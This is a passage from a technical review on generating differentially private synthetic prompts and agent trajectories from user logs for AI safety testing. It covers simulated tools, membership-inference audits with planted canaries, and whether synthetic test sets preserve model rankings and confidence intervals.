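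(The paper gives delta as 0 for these experiments. Methods that add Gaussian noise can't achieve that, so the stated guarantee can't be exactly right.)

Such a grammar would catch a missing bracket in a tool call but not a wrong appointment number. The measure of how closely two parts relate would also miss the wrong number, because by default it compares meanings, and A-4417 means much the same as A-4471. Synthetic trajectories also need a program that checks whether every identifier in a call appeared in an earlier message or result.

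### A possible design

One way to build synthetic trajectories is to use the logs only for the order of tools and to invent everything else:

1. Limit how many trajectories each user contributes, and reduce each trajectory to its sequence of tool names. Fit a model of these sequences under DP.
2. Draw a new sequence from this model. Give it to a public language model with the tools' documentation, and have it write a user request, arguments and results that fit the sequence.
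3. Check the format of every call, the identifiers, and whether the results are consistent with earlier changes. Repair or discard trajectories that fail.
4. Cut the trajectory at some point and give the first part to the candidate model. When the candidate makes tool calls of its own, a simulator answers them.
5. Grade what the candidate did.

Only the first step uses the logs, so the later steps don't increase epsilon. Nobody has tested the full design, so it is unknown whether the parts work together. The evidence on differentially private models of event order comes from business records, the evidence on writing trajectories and checking their format comes from work that is mostly not private, and the evidence on simulated tools comes from OpenAI's experiments with real trajectories.

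### Learning the order of tools

The simplest way to model tool order is to count how often each tool follows each other tool, then add noise to the counts. Allowing longer trajectories requires more noise. A trajectory with $L$ transitions can change the counts by $L$ in total, so Laplace noise needs a scale of $L/\varepsilon$. With a limit of 200 transitions and $\varepsilon = 1$, each noisy count has a 95% chance of being within about 600 of the true count.

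Noise of this size barely affects the counts of common transitions, which might occur hundreds of thousands of times. But if the agent switched off a backup and then deleted a folder in 30 trajectories, the noise would hide that count completely. Dividing each trajectory's counts by 200 would reduce the noise to about 3, but it would also reduce the 30 to 0.15. If a tester names the pattern in advance, the developer can count each trajectory at most once and publish the total with noise of about 3, as with prompts.

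A model of pairs also predicts each call from only the one before it, so it may produce a sequence that moves an appointment without first looking one up.

Researchers who study business processes have worked on a similar problem for years. Their event logs record, for example, that 13 patients went through registration, a visit, a blood test, another visit and release, in that order. *Releasing Differentially Private Event Logs Using Generative Models* (Wangelik, Rafiei et al., 2025) describes the weaknesses of older methods. Some build up possible sequences step by step and add noise to their counts. These methods must limit sequence length, and they invent sequences that nobody followed and sometimes drop common real ones. Others leave out sequences that too few people followed.

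Thresholds of that kind fail when nearly every sequence is different. In one hospital log, 1,050 sepsis patients followed 846 different sequences, though there were only 16 possible events and patients had about 14 events each. Agents with hundreds of calls would have even fewer sequences in common.

Wangelik and colleagues instead trained neural networks on the sequences with DP-SGD. On a log of 7,554 support cases, their networks still produced output when delta was below 0.001, while the threshold method lost many sequences. These low values matter because delta should be at most about 0.0001 for a log of this size. However, on a log of loan applications with only 17 different sequences, the older methods did better when the privacy settings were looser.

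Their strictest results are hard to take at face value. They report that one network worked on the sepsis log at epsilon = 0.001. With a delta of $10^{-6}$, group privacy implies that any output would be at most about 2.9 times as likely with all 1,050 patients as with none, apart from a small allowance for delta. A network under that limit can learn almost nothing from the log. Its apparent success probably came from something else, perhaps from tuning the settings for each log, which the privacy accounting they describe does not cover.

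For some agents, the order of tool calls contains little information. A coding agent might use the same tool 200 times to run commands, and everything of interest would be in the arguments.

### Writing the requests and arguments

Language models can write trajectories without running real tools. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) has a model write new trajectories from an existing one, including the tools' results. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026), from IBM, generates conversations with tool calls for environments that don't track changes between calls, and reports that training on them improved models' scores on tool-use benchmarks. To keep arguments consistent, a generator can first plan which arguments come from the outputs of earlier calls. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large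 Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) marks such arguments in its plans, for example as the output of step 1.

These methods are designed to train or evaluate agents on useful tasks, and none of them includes a privacy guarantee. A test set made from logs should also contain tasks in roughly the proportions that users request them. If a public model is given only the sequence "find, list, move, email", it might write about a haircut, a dentist or a car repair. It has no other information from the log, so the dialysis patient's request would appear only by chance.

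A developer could restore some of the content by training the request writer on the logs with DP. *SYNAPSE* (Chakraborty and Gupta, 2026) is the closest published work. It is designed to let organizations share what their agents have learned about choosing tools without sharing users' requests. The system releases a noisy count of how often people used each tool, along with a generator trained with DP-SGD to write requests from a tool's public documentation. The counts determine how many requests the generator writes for each tool.

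The test used 4,306 requests for a catalog of 2,159 tools, with a total epsilon of 4. Given only the tools' documentation, a search program put a correct tool among its top five for 32.5% of requests whose tools had usage records. Adding synthetic requests from the private generator raised this to 57.4%, close to the 58.9% reached by adding real requests instead. An untrained generator with the same noisy counts reached 47.2%, so the private training helped. With a second search program, the gap was smaller, at 60.2% for the private generator and 56.4% for the untrained one.

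Noise also produced synthetic requests for unused tools. Of the 1,602 tools that no request in the data had used, about 260 received synthetic requests with one search program's settings and about 700 with the other's. Synthetic trajectories built from these noisy counts would include tasks that no user had asked for.

These experiments cover single requests and the tools that served them, but not the tool calls and results that followed. Language models also wrote the requests, which may make them easier to imitate than requests typed by people. Chakraborty and Gupta generated their noise from public seeds to make the results reproducible, so the benchmark's outputs are not themselves private.

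### Starting from a profile of each user

Another approach starts from users instead of tools. The developer summarizes each user's activity in a short profile, generates synthetic profiles from these under DP, and has a language model act out each synthetic profile. This handles long histories well because each user contributes only one profile, however many calls they made.

*Evaluating LLM Simulators as Differentially Private Data Generators* (Bouzid, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study done at the bank Capital One, generated synthetic transactions from a public dataset of simulated card payments. It reduced about 24 million transactions by 2,000 users to 27 statistics per user, such as age, income and average payment. AIM, a DP method for tables, produced synthetic profiles from these statistics. *PersonaLedger* (2026), a simulator that combines a language model with rule-based checks,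 then used the profiles to write transactions for each synthetic user.

To test the synthetic transactions, the researchers trained a fraud detector on them and ran it on the original ones. They scored the detector by AUC, the chance that it rates a random fraudulent payment as more suspicious than a random legitimate one. Random guessing would score 0.5. For comparison, they used AIM to generate transactions directly, without a language model.

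| Source of training data | Epsilon = 1 | Epsilon = 5 | Epsilon = 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated from DP profiles | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Generated directly with AIM | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The simulated data did best under the strongest privacy, which suggests that noise was not the main problem. Bouzid and colleagues blame the language model's assumptions about typical customers. About 80% of the users it generated were retired, compared with about 50% in the original data. The simulated payments clustered between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. and lacked the evening and night payments found in the original data. Simple attributes such as gender and day of the week matched the original data accurately.

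They measured this drift by total variation distance, which for shares $p_i$ in the original data and $q_i$ in the synthetic data is

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| .$$

If the share of retired people shifts from 50% to 80%, the distance is 0.30. The average distance across all attributes was 0.30 to 0.34 for the simulator and 0.05 for AIM. *Profile-then-Simulate* (Bouzid, 2026), a talk on the same work, concludes that "More epsilon doesn't help when the LLM ignores what you give it."

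The comparison exaggerates the simulator's disadvantage in fraud detection. Its training data had about 5,000 transactions, of which 3% (roughly 150) were fraudulent, while AIM's had 80,000, of which 25% (roughly 20,000) were fraudulent. The privacy guarantees also differ. AIM's direct version treats each transaction as a record, so its epsilon apparently applies to one payment, while the epsilon for the profiles applies to everything a user did. The original transactions were also simulated, so the study doesn't show how well either method reproduces actual customers.

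The drift would still be a serious problem for a safety test, which needs unusual behavior. Here, the drift removed details such as payments at 3 a.m. A model that writes agent tasks from a profile may similarly default to typical users with tidy requests. Bouzid recommends generating data directly when there are fewer than about 20 attributes and using language models only for richer profiles. Agent logs are far richer, so developers may have to use a language model and check its output for drift.

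### Simulating the tools

The candidate model's tool calls need responses, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They tested how realistic the simulation was on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees who used Codex, the company's coding agent.

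GPT-5.4 had carried out the original tasks. The researchers had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each, with GPT-5.4 simulating the tools. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, saw the shared beginning and both endings and had to pick the real one. Without additional context, the simulated ending passed as real 11.6% of the time. With all the context the researchers could supply, it passed 49.5% of the time; 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the endings apart.

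The simulator had four kinds of additional context:

- The original trajectory, so that it could give the same answer to the same call, including failures.
- The project's code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where it could run commands and return the true output.
- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services.

Each kind appeared to help by itself, and the benefits added up. Replaying GPT-5.4's own tasks to GPT-5.4 with simulated tools gave misbehavior rates similar to those in real use. The 49.5% is probably somewhat favorable, because the sample included only tasks for which OpenAI had the full code, and because the researchers tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds. A different judge might detect things this one missed.

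A private release would leave out this context, because the original trajectories, the code and the past results are the private data. Outside testers also wouldn't have access to a company's internal network. A laboratory with only synthetic trajectories would start much closer to the 11.6% condition.

It might still do better than 11.6%. OpenAI's simulator had to imitate a particular project that it couldn't see, while a synthetic task has no real project to match and only has to be consistent. The synthetic trajectory can replace the original as the simulator's record of what each tool has returned so far. For coding tasks, the developer could build the synthetic request around a public code project, so that most commands can be run rather than simulated. Nobody has measured how much these substitutes help, and public projects may lack the features of private code that cause problems for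 agents.

The database of past results can also be partly replaced by ordinary code that simulates the tools. *MCP-Persona* (2026) bases this code on records of how the real tools behave. It found that simulators based on documentation alone returned generic error messages where the real servers return specific codes. A developer can collect these records without user data by calling the tools with invented inputs.

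A safety test also needs a simulator that returns sensible results for unexpected tool calls. The simulator in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* returns an uninformative result unless the agent's call matches the planned solution. That is enough to measure task completion. But if a candidate model tries to open the patient's full medical record, which it doesn't need for rescheduling, the simulator has to return a record so that the tester can see what the model does with the contents.

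Realistic failures matter for the same reason. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, and that the original trajectory helped their simulator reproduce such failures. A public model that writes trajectories from documentation may make most calls succeed, and a strict format check would delete some of the broken calls that real agents make. The developer could count each type of failure in the logs, add noise to the counts, and have the simulator produce failures at the resulting rates.

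## Attacks that test whether the released text leaks

Before releasing synthetic prompts or trajectories, a developer can audit them by attacking them as an outsider would, trying to tell from the released text alone which records went into the generator. Audits are worthwhile even for a method with a formal guarantee, because the program may contain a mistake and epsilon describes a worst case that may be far from what happens in practice.

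### How an audit works

Most audits use membership inference:

1. The auditor picks a set of target records and adds a random half of them to the private data.
2. The developer runs the generator as usual and produces a release.
3. The attack gives every target a score for how strongly the release suggests that it was in the data, such as its similarity to the nearest synthetic text.
4. The auditor checks whether the targets that went in score higher than those that stayed out.

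The usual summary of an attack's success is the AUC, here the chance that a random target from the data scores higher than a random target left out. An attack that recognizes 5% of the included records with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of about 0.53, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing, even though those 5% have no privacy.

Auditors therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. They set the score threshold so that the attack wrongly flags, say, 1% of the left-out targets, then measure the share of included targets it flags. In the same example, this share is about 6%, six times the rate from random guessing.

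Differential privacy limits both measures. Write TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates. Applying the definition to the releases that lead the attack to flag a target, and then to all other releases, gives

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta, \qquad 1-\mathrm{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-\mathrm{TPR}) + \delta .$$

When delta is negligible, these limits imply that the AUC is at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

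| Epsilon | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible TPR at 5% FPR |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 36.9% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 98.3% |
| 10 | over 0.999 | over 99.9% |

At epsilon = 4 or more, the privacy guarantee alone hardly limits an attacker, so an audit is the main evidence of how much the released text leaks.

The first inequality also turns a successful attack into a lower bound on epsilon:

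$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}} .$$

An attack that flags 75% of the included targets and 25% of the excluded ones shows that epsilon is at least $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. This would disprove a developer's claim of 0.5, provided the audit had enough targets to rule out luck.

### Planting texts that leave a trace

Auditors often plant invented texts, called canaries, in the private data. When the attacker has access to the model, a good canary is a string of unlikely words, because the model can predict it only by memorizing it. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) found in *The Canary's Echo* that such canaries work poorly when the attacker sees only synthetic text. A generator asked for ordinary messages almost never produces such a string, so the synthetic text gives little sign that the generator memorized it.

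Their solution is a canary with an ordinary beginning and an unlikely ending. The generator often writes something like the beginning, and then tends to continue toward the ending it memorized. The attacker doesn't need to find the whole canary in the release. A simple attack counts pairs of neighboring words in the synthetic text and calculates how likely those counts make the canary $c$:

$$s(c) = \sum_i \log \frac{\#(c_{i-1}, c_i) + 1}{\#(c_{i-1}) + V},$$

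where $\#$ is the number of times a word or pair occurs and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Meeus and colleagues compared the score with scores from other generators, trained with and without the canary, to correct for texts that are likely anyway. The attacks reached an AUC of 0.62 to 0.77, but the generator had no DP and each canary appeared 12 to 16 times in its training data.

Google researchers later found a much stronger attack, described in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 without DP on emails from the energy company Enron and used it to generate 100,000 synthetic emails. They then fine-tuned a second model on the synthetic emails and checked which canaries had become more likely under that model. This works because a canary can slightly shift the words and topics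 of thousands of texts without appearing in any of them, and the second model adds up these shifts.

They also had a language model write the canaries at a high temperature, which produces emails that start sensibly and then turn strange. The table shows the share of 3,000 planted texts that each attack found at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Planted text | Copies of each | Word-pair attack | Second-model attack |
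|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model-written email, temperature 2 | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Ordinary beginning, unlikely ending | 10 | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Real email | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Model-written email, temperature 2 | 3 | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The word-pair attack did little better than guessing on the same releases. It ran here without the comparison generators, which would have strengthened both attacks. An auditor who knew only the word-pair attack would have concluded that the synthetic emails were nearly safe.

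Attacks on the fine-tuned model were even stronger than attacks on the text it generated. Releasing a fixed set of prompts is therefore safer in practice than releasing the model, even though both have the same formal privacy guarantee.

Planting canaries may distort a test set. Ten copies each of 3,000 canaries made up 6.4% of the training emails, and a generator trained on that many may write prompts that resemble them. Mitchell and colleagues prefer to audit the same training run that produces the release, with fewer canaries if necessary. If even a few canaries would distort the misbehavior rate, the developer could train a second generator just for the audit.

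### Matches that occur by chance

Another approach is to search the release for details that belong to one real user, such as a phone number. Some matches will be coincidences, since a generator that has learned a city's area code will sometimes write a resident's number. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) use a control group to separate coincidences from leaks. They withhold a random part of the private data from the generator, then compare how often the synthetic text matches the withheld users with how often it matches the users whose data the generator saw. If it matches both groups equally often, the matches are not evidence that the generator revealed anyone's data.

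They call these coincidental matches phantom disclosures. In a finance dataset, 271 of 763 matches of personal information were phantoms, so a raw count would have greatly overstated the leakage. This audit needs no planted texts and works with any generator, but the developer must withhold some of the data from the generator. If a log had 30 questions from dialysis patients about the same drug and the developer withheld half of the log, the generator would see only about 15.

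### Audits of unusual records

An average over random records can hide a few that are badly exposed. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, therefore tested unusual records separately. They used four collections:

- 604 hospital discharge summaries
- 5,102 patients' posts about psychiatric drugs
- 3,876 items of financial news
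- 4,942 EU legal documents

The researchers tested three generators built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2: fine-tuning with DP-SGD, private evolution (Aug-PE) and steering with a noisy vector (EPSVec). They ran each one without privacy noise and at epsilon = 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. For every combination of generator and privacy setting, they produced 100 releases, about half from data that included one target record, and calculated 32 attack scores, including measures of shared phrases and distances between embeddings. Giving the attacker similar real texts, or the ability to run the generator, changed the average AUC by less than 0.01.

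Some targets were outliers, whose embeddings were far from the average. Another group had rare labels: posts with a combination of labels that occurred at most ten times, legal documents with a combination that occurred at most three times, and summaries of patients with at least eight of the listed conditions. The table gives the best AUC for rare-label records with the fine-tuned generator, followed in brackets by the true-positive rate at 5% false positives.

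| Rare-label records | No privacy | Epsilon = 4 | Epsilon = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patients' posts | 0.86 (59%) | 0.59 (13%) | 0.58 (11%) |
| Hospital summaries | 0.77 (28%) | 0.56 (8%) | 0.58 (3%) |
| EU legal documents | 0.64 (23%) | 0.57 (9%) | 0.57 (6%) |

Without DP, the leakage is serious even though each target, unlike the canaries, appeared only once. The AUC for outliers was 0.79 to 0.83 in three of the four collections. EPSVec without noise leaked much less, with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.62 for records with rare labels, and adding noise made no consistent difference.

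Sun and colleagues conclude that some leakage remains at every epsilon they tested. The evidence is weak because each AUC behind that conclusion is the best of 32 scores, chosen after the researchers knew which records had been included. With about 50 included and 50 left-out targets, the AUC of an uninformative score varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.05, so the best of 32 can come close to 0.6 by chance. When the researchers selected and combined scores on separate data, as a real attacker would have to, the AUC under DP was typically between 0.44 and 0.57. Without DP, the same attack still reached 0.76 to 0.79 on outliers in the three collections that leaked most.

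The results for outliers in the financial news also look like chance. Their AUC rose from 0.60 at epsilon = 4 to 0.65 at epsilon = 0.5, although stronger privacy should lower it. At epsilon = 0.5, the attack found 16% of the included records at a 5% false positive rate, about twice the DP limit of 8.2%. In this experiment the target replaced another record, which doubles the effective epsilon and raises the limit to 13.6%, but 16% is still above it. The guarantee may have been faulty, but chance is more likely because 16% of about 50 records is only eight.

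Another finding was that, under DP, the most exposed tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the measured leakage. Random noise would produce a similar figure, so this is weak evidence that a few people bear most of the risk. If nothing leaked and the measurements followed a bell curve around zero, the top tenth would account for about 44% of the positive total.

Larger experiments could settle these questions, but they take a lot of computing time. The 100 releases for a single combination took 27 to 30 hours on one graphics processor.

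### Whether testers want the most exposed records

Sun and colleagues compared outliers with random records by putting both in one group and attacking them under identical conditions. For EU legal documents without DP, the attack identified 50% of the included outliers and 12% of the ordinary records at a 5% false positive rate. For patients' posts at epsilon = 4, it identified 7% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The attack's AUC was still 0.13 higher for the outliers than for the ordinary records (95% interval 0.02 to 0.24).

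Records with rare labels were not consistently easier to detect than random ones. With DP fine-tuning at epsilon = 4, the AUC difference ranged from −0.03 to +0.06, depending on the collection and the attacker's knowledge. The researchers also couldn't predict exposure well from a record's length, its distance from the average or its number of near-duplicates. A developer therefore can't make a release safe by first removing conversations that look risky.

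None of these audits used dangerous prompts, but there is reason to expect that some of the requests testers want would be exposed. Like the canaries that leave a trace, a pregnant dialysis patient's question has a common beginning (a question about medicines in pregnancy) and an unlikely detail. If she is the only person who asked it, and no public model would have written it, its rarity makes it useful to the tester but also means that releasing it exposes her.

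This conflict mostly disappears when enough people ask the same thing. With the threshold method and settings described earlier, a category with 30 conversations is almost certain to appear in the release, and so is one with 29. An attacker who sees the category therefore learns almost nothing about whether a particular user asked. With 14 conversations, the probability is 44%, but without that user's conversation it would be 16%, so seeing the category is a real clue that the user asked. Audits of single records can't detect a secret that all 30 people share. Semantic support protection addresses that risk.

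### Leakage from rewritten records

A developer could have a language model rewrite each conversation instead of fitting a private generator. In October 2026, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this approach in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, using 5,000 artificial medical records. They planted 100 more patients, each taking a drug with an invented name, and included each patient's record between 1 and 64 times.

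One set of rewrites was a plain paraphrase that preserved every medical fact. For the other, the instructions also told the model to replace rare or distinctive details with plausible fictional ones. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten records, gave it the beginning of each planted record, and ranked the true drug name among 6,301 invented names by how likely the model found it. The exposure score is

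$$\log_2\frac{6301}{\text{rank}},$$

which is 12.6 when the true name comes first and averages about 1.4 for random ranks. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5:

| What the model was trained on | Exposure | True name ranked first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 1.49 | 0% |
| Original records | 12.22 | 86% |
| Records without names, addresses and similar identifiers | 12.16 | 87% |
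| Paraphrases by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 12% |
| Privacy-aware rewrites by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.94 | 24% |
| Privacy-aware rewrites by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 5% |
| Original records, with DP-SGD at epsilon = 8 | 1.74 | 0% |

Removing identifiers did nothing to hide the drug. Privacy-aware rewriting by a strong model protected privacy almost as well as DP-SGD on average, and a model trained on the rewritten text predicted new medical records better than the one trained with DP-SGD.

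The average hides individual failures, though. Among the 20 planted patients whose records appeared 16 times, the model trained on GPT-5.5's privacy-aware rewrites would write one patient's drug name in 0.5% of attempts, and the next most exposed name in about one in 100 billion attempts. GPT-5.5 probably missed the first patient's drug in at least one of the 16 copies. A DP guarantee covers every patient, whereas rewriting protects a patient only if the rewriter catches the sensitive detail in every copy.

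The study's attacks targeted models trained on the rewrites. This makes rewriting look safer than it would be for a public test set, whose text anyone can read. In one example, GPT-5.5's plain paraphrase still contained the patient's full name, address and social security number, along with the invented drug. The privacy-aware version changed all of these but kept most of a list of 29 medical and social problems in the original order, which someone who knew the patient might recognize.

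Privacy-aware rewriting also removes details that a safety tester needs. Following the instruction to replace rare details would turn the dialysis patient's question into a more common one. In the same example, GPT-5.5 replaced a history of heart bypass surgery with a different heart procedure, which could change what medical advice is dangerous.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed attack shows only that one method didn't work on one release. Mitchell and colleagues demonstrated this by training a model with almost no privacy noise. Their noise multiplier was about 0.004, compared with 0.81 in Yu and colleagues' study, so the formal guarantee was meaningless. Yet none of the older kinds of canary revealed leakage above the level corresponding to epsilon = 1.1, even when the researchers attacked the model itself, though some of their new canaries did.

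The same caution applies to RPSG, whose guarantee covers only the choice between rewritten versions of a record. Ma and Rajtmajer report attacks with an AUC of about 0.5, which is roughly chance, but this result can't replace a guarantee for the whole pipeline. Ponomareva and colleagues note that simple membership attacks often fail on large language models even where better ones succeed.

Amin and colleagues argue that a failed attack is still informative if the audit looked for the kinds of disclosure that matter and found few examples. For example, a developer who searches for phone numbers and finds no more matches than in the control group has some evidence that the released text doesn't leak phone numbers, but no evidence about unusual medical histories.

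### Errors in claimed guarantees

Some mistakes make the stated epsilon wrong or misleading, and a standard audit can easily miss them.

A common mistake is to describe a guarantee for single conversations as if it protected users, who may each contribute many. An audit that plants each text only once also fails to measure the risk to these users. In the Enron experiment, the attack found 2.4% of the model-written emails planted three times and 32.7% of those planted ten times. To test the risk to heavy users, the auditor should invent some and plant many related conversations for each.

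Developers also often leave tuning out of the total privacy loss. Training 20 generators at epsilon = 2 each and releasing the best one gives a total epsilon of 40 by simple addition, before counting the comparisons with the real logs. An audit that starts after the settings are fixed can't detect leakage through the tuning. To detect it, the auditor would have to plant the texts before the first run and repeat the whole search.

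Noise can also be too small because the calculation underestimates how much one record can change. RPSG gives each rewritten version a score between 0 and 1, and Ma and Rajtmajer set the noise as if a record could change only one score, but all the scores depend on the same record. Changing that record can move the gap between two versions' scores from +1 to −1, a change of 2, while the noise in the gap is only $\sqrt{2}$ times the noise in one score. The noise should therefore be at least $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, even if the versions were public.

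The hardest error to detect arises when the public base model was trained on private text. If a company trained it on all its chat logs, the generator may reveal details about any user, including those in the control group. The synthetic text would then match both groups equally often, and the audit would count real leaks as phantoms. Amin and colleagues designed the comparison to measure only what the generator adds to the base model's existing risk. The control group is a fair baseline for total leakage only if the base model was not trained on either group's conversations, for example because they all took place after its training cutoff.

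## Whether a synthetic test set leads to the same conclusions

A synthetic test set that passes a privacy audit can still lead testers to wrong conclusions about a model. Testers may want to know how often one model misbehaves (a rate), whether a new model is better or worse than the old one (a direction of change), or how several models compare (a ranking).

A synthetic test set can rank models correctly but give the wrong failure rates, or the reverse. In the invented example below, which shows failures per 100,000 replies, set 1 halves every model's failure rate. Set 2 reproduces ordinary prompts well but contains none of the rare ones, on which model C fails badly.

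| Model | Real log | Synthetic set 1 | Synthetic set 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 50 | 95 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 75 |
| C | 90 | 45 | 40 |

Set 1's failure rates are off by a factor of two for every model, but they put the models in the right order. Set 2 has a smaller average error and is nearly right about A and B, but it wrongly makes C look safest. A developer who relied on Set 2 to replace B with C would expect failures to fall by almost half, but they would rise slightly.

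Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by checking every pair of models:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Set 1 scores 1, and set 2, which orders two of the three pairs of models correctly, scores 0.33. Spearman's correlation has the same range but compares each model's position in the two rankings.

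### Repeating published findings on synthetic data

The most thorough research on this question concerns tables of survey answers and medical measurements. Rosenblatt, Herman and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Parity*, reproduced the findings of eight published social science papers using the original data, then checked whether those findings held on DP synthetic data. They turned each finding into a condition a program could check, usually that one number is larger than another.

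They tested six generators at epsilons from about 0.05 to 7.4, fitting each generator ten times per setting and drawing 25 datasets from each fit. The "parity" of a finding is the share of trials in which it came out the same as on the original data.

The best generators achieved high parity on five of the eight papers, and all six generators reproduced every finding from two of the papers. Exact values were harder to reproduce. For example, the generators had difficulty matching an average of 12.53 years of schooling within the permitted tolerance at every epsilon. A synthetic dataset may therefore be more reliable for comparisons than for rates, as in set 1 above.

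Changing epsilon made little difference. Most of the easy findings could still be reproduced at an epsilon of 0.05, and the hard ones could not be reproduced even at 7.4. Rosenblatt and colleagues suspect that a generator's structure matters more than the amount of noise. This fits the experiments on text, where weakening the privacy guarantee often recovered little of the missing content.

One of the hardest papers had the most records (293,581) and the fewest variables (six). The researchers say this combination made it sensitive to noise in the counts, but that explanation is doubtful because the same noise should affect larger counts less. Another hard paper used 27 weakly related variables from only 1,762 people. Chat logs are probably more like this second dataset, since conversations also have many weakly related features.

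Parity scores should be compared with what pure noise and resampled real data would produce. A condition such as "A is larger than B" holds about half the time in pure noise, so a parity of 50% can be worthless. When Rosenblatt and colleagues resampled the original data, over 97% of the findings held every time. The other three findings sometimes failed even on real data, so no generator should have to reproduce them every time.

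Retraining a generator changed the results much more than drawing another dataset from the same trained generator. A developer who draws ten synthetic test sets from one generator will therefore underestimate how much the results depend on the noise in the generator's training.

### Differences that exist only in the synthetic data

Repeating published findings on synthetic data can't reveal the false findings that researchers would have published if they had only had that data. Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues (2024) looked for such false findings in *Does differentially private synthetic data lead to synthetic discoveries?*. They drew two groups from the same distribution, made a DP synthetic version, and ran a standard significance test, the Mann–Whitney U test, on it. Since both groups came from the same distribution, the test should have reported a difference at most 5% of the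 time. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting, with five generators.

Four of the five produced too many false differences:

- A noisy histogram and Private-PGM, which fits a statistical model to noisy tables, did so at epsilons below 5. With 20,000 records, an epsilon of 1 was enough to avoid the problem.
- MWEM, which adjusts a distribution step by step to match noisy counts, did so even at epsilon = 10.
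- A neural network trained with DP had a very high rate of false differences, and weaker privacy made it worse.

The fifth, a smoothed histogram, stayed within the 5% limit but missed most real differences at low epsilons. It found them reliably only when epsilon was at least 5 and the original dataset was large.

In one example, the original groups, totaling 500 records, gave a p-value of 0.90, showing no sign of a difference. The noisy histogram at epsilon = 0.1 gave a p-value of 0.00002. In another experiment, the test seemed to detect real differences more often in the synthetic data than in the original data. This happened because the generators had added false differences strong enough to detect, while the real ones were often too weak.

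A comparison of two models can go wrong in the same way, even though both answer the same prompts. Suppose model A fails on 1% of medical questions, model B fails on 1% of coding questions, and neither fails on anything else. If each subject makes up 10% of the log, both models have a misbehavior rate of 0.1%. Now suppose noise changes the shares to 12% medical and 8% coding. On a million synthetic prompts, A fails about 1,200 times and B about 800 times. The gap is roughly nine times its standard error, so A would almost certainly look worse in a significance test.

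Montoya Perez and colleagues also ran a DP version of the test directly on the original data. It stayed close to the 5% limit and always outperformed tests on synthetic data. Synthetic data is therefore most useful when testers don't yet know which comparisons they will want to run.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow

Testers usually report a rate with a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. An ordinary interval treats synthetic prompts as if real users had written them. For a generator that is right on average, the variance of an estimated rate $\hat r$ has roughly three parts:

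$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r) \approx \underbrace{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}_{\text{size of the log}} + \underbrace{V_{\text{noise}}}_{\text{privacy noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{r(1-r)}{m}}_{\text{size of the synthetic set}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of real records and $m$ the number of synthetic prompts. The ordinary interval includes only the last part. (If testers care only about the rate on this particular log, rather than among users in general, the first part drops out.)

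*Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families* (Asiaee and Pal, 2026) measured how much this matters for the average of 1,000 simulated numbers. Ordinary 95% intervals from a synthetic dataset contained the true average 14.6% of the time at epsilon = 0.1, 67.9% at epsilon = 1 and 84.8% at epsilon = 5. The formula above gives about 83% with no privacy noise, so the remaining error at epsilon = 5 comes from ignoring the limited size of the original data.

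The intervals contained the true value 68.5% of the time when the synthetic dataset was as large as the original, but only 13.6% of the time when it was 50 times as large. A tester who runs a model on 30 million synthetic prompts will learn its failure rate on the generator's prompts very precisely, but the rate on real prompts may be well outside the interval.

Räisä, Kaski and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, describe a way to get honest intervals from tables:

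1. The developer chooses counts that matter for the analysis, such as how many people have each combination of two attributes, and adds noise to them.
2. Since the developer knows how much noise they added, a statistical model can work out which true distributions could plausibly have produced the noisy counts.
3. The developer draws many of these distributions and generates one synthetic dataset from each.
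4. The analyst estimates the result on every dataset and combines the estimates with formulas known as Rubin's rules.

All the datasets come from one set of noisy counts, so making more of them costs no further privacy. If there are $M$ datasets, $b$ is the variance between their estimates, and $\bar v$ is the average variance that an ordinary analysis reports for one dataset, the total variance is

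$$T = \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right) b - \bar v .$$

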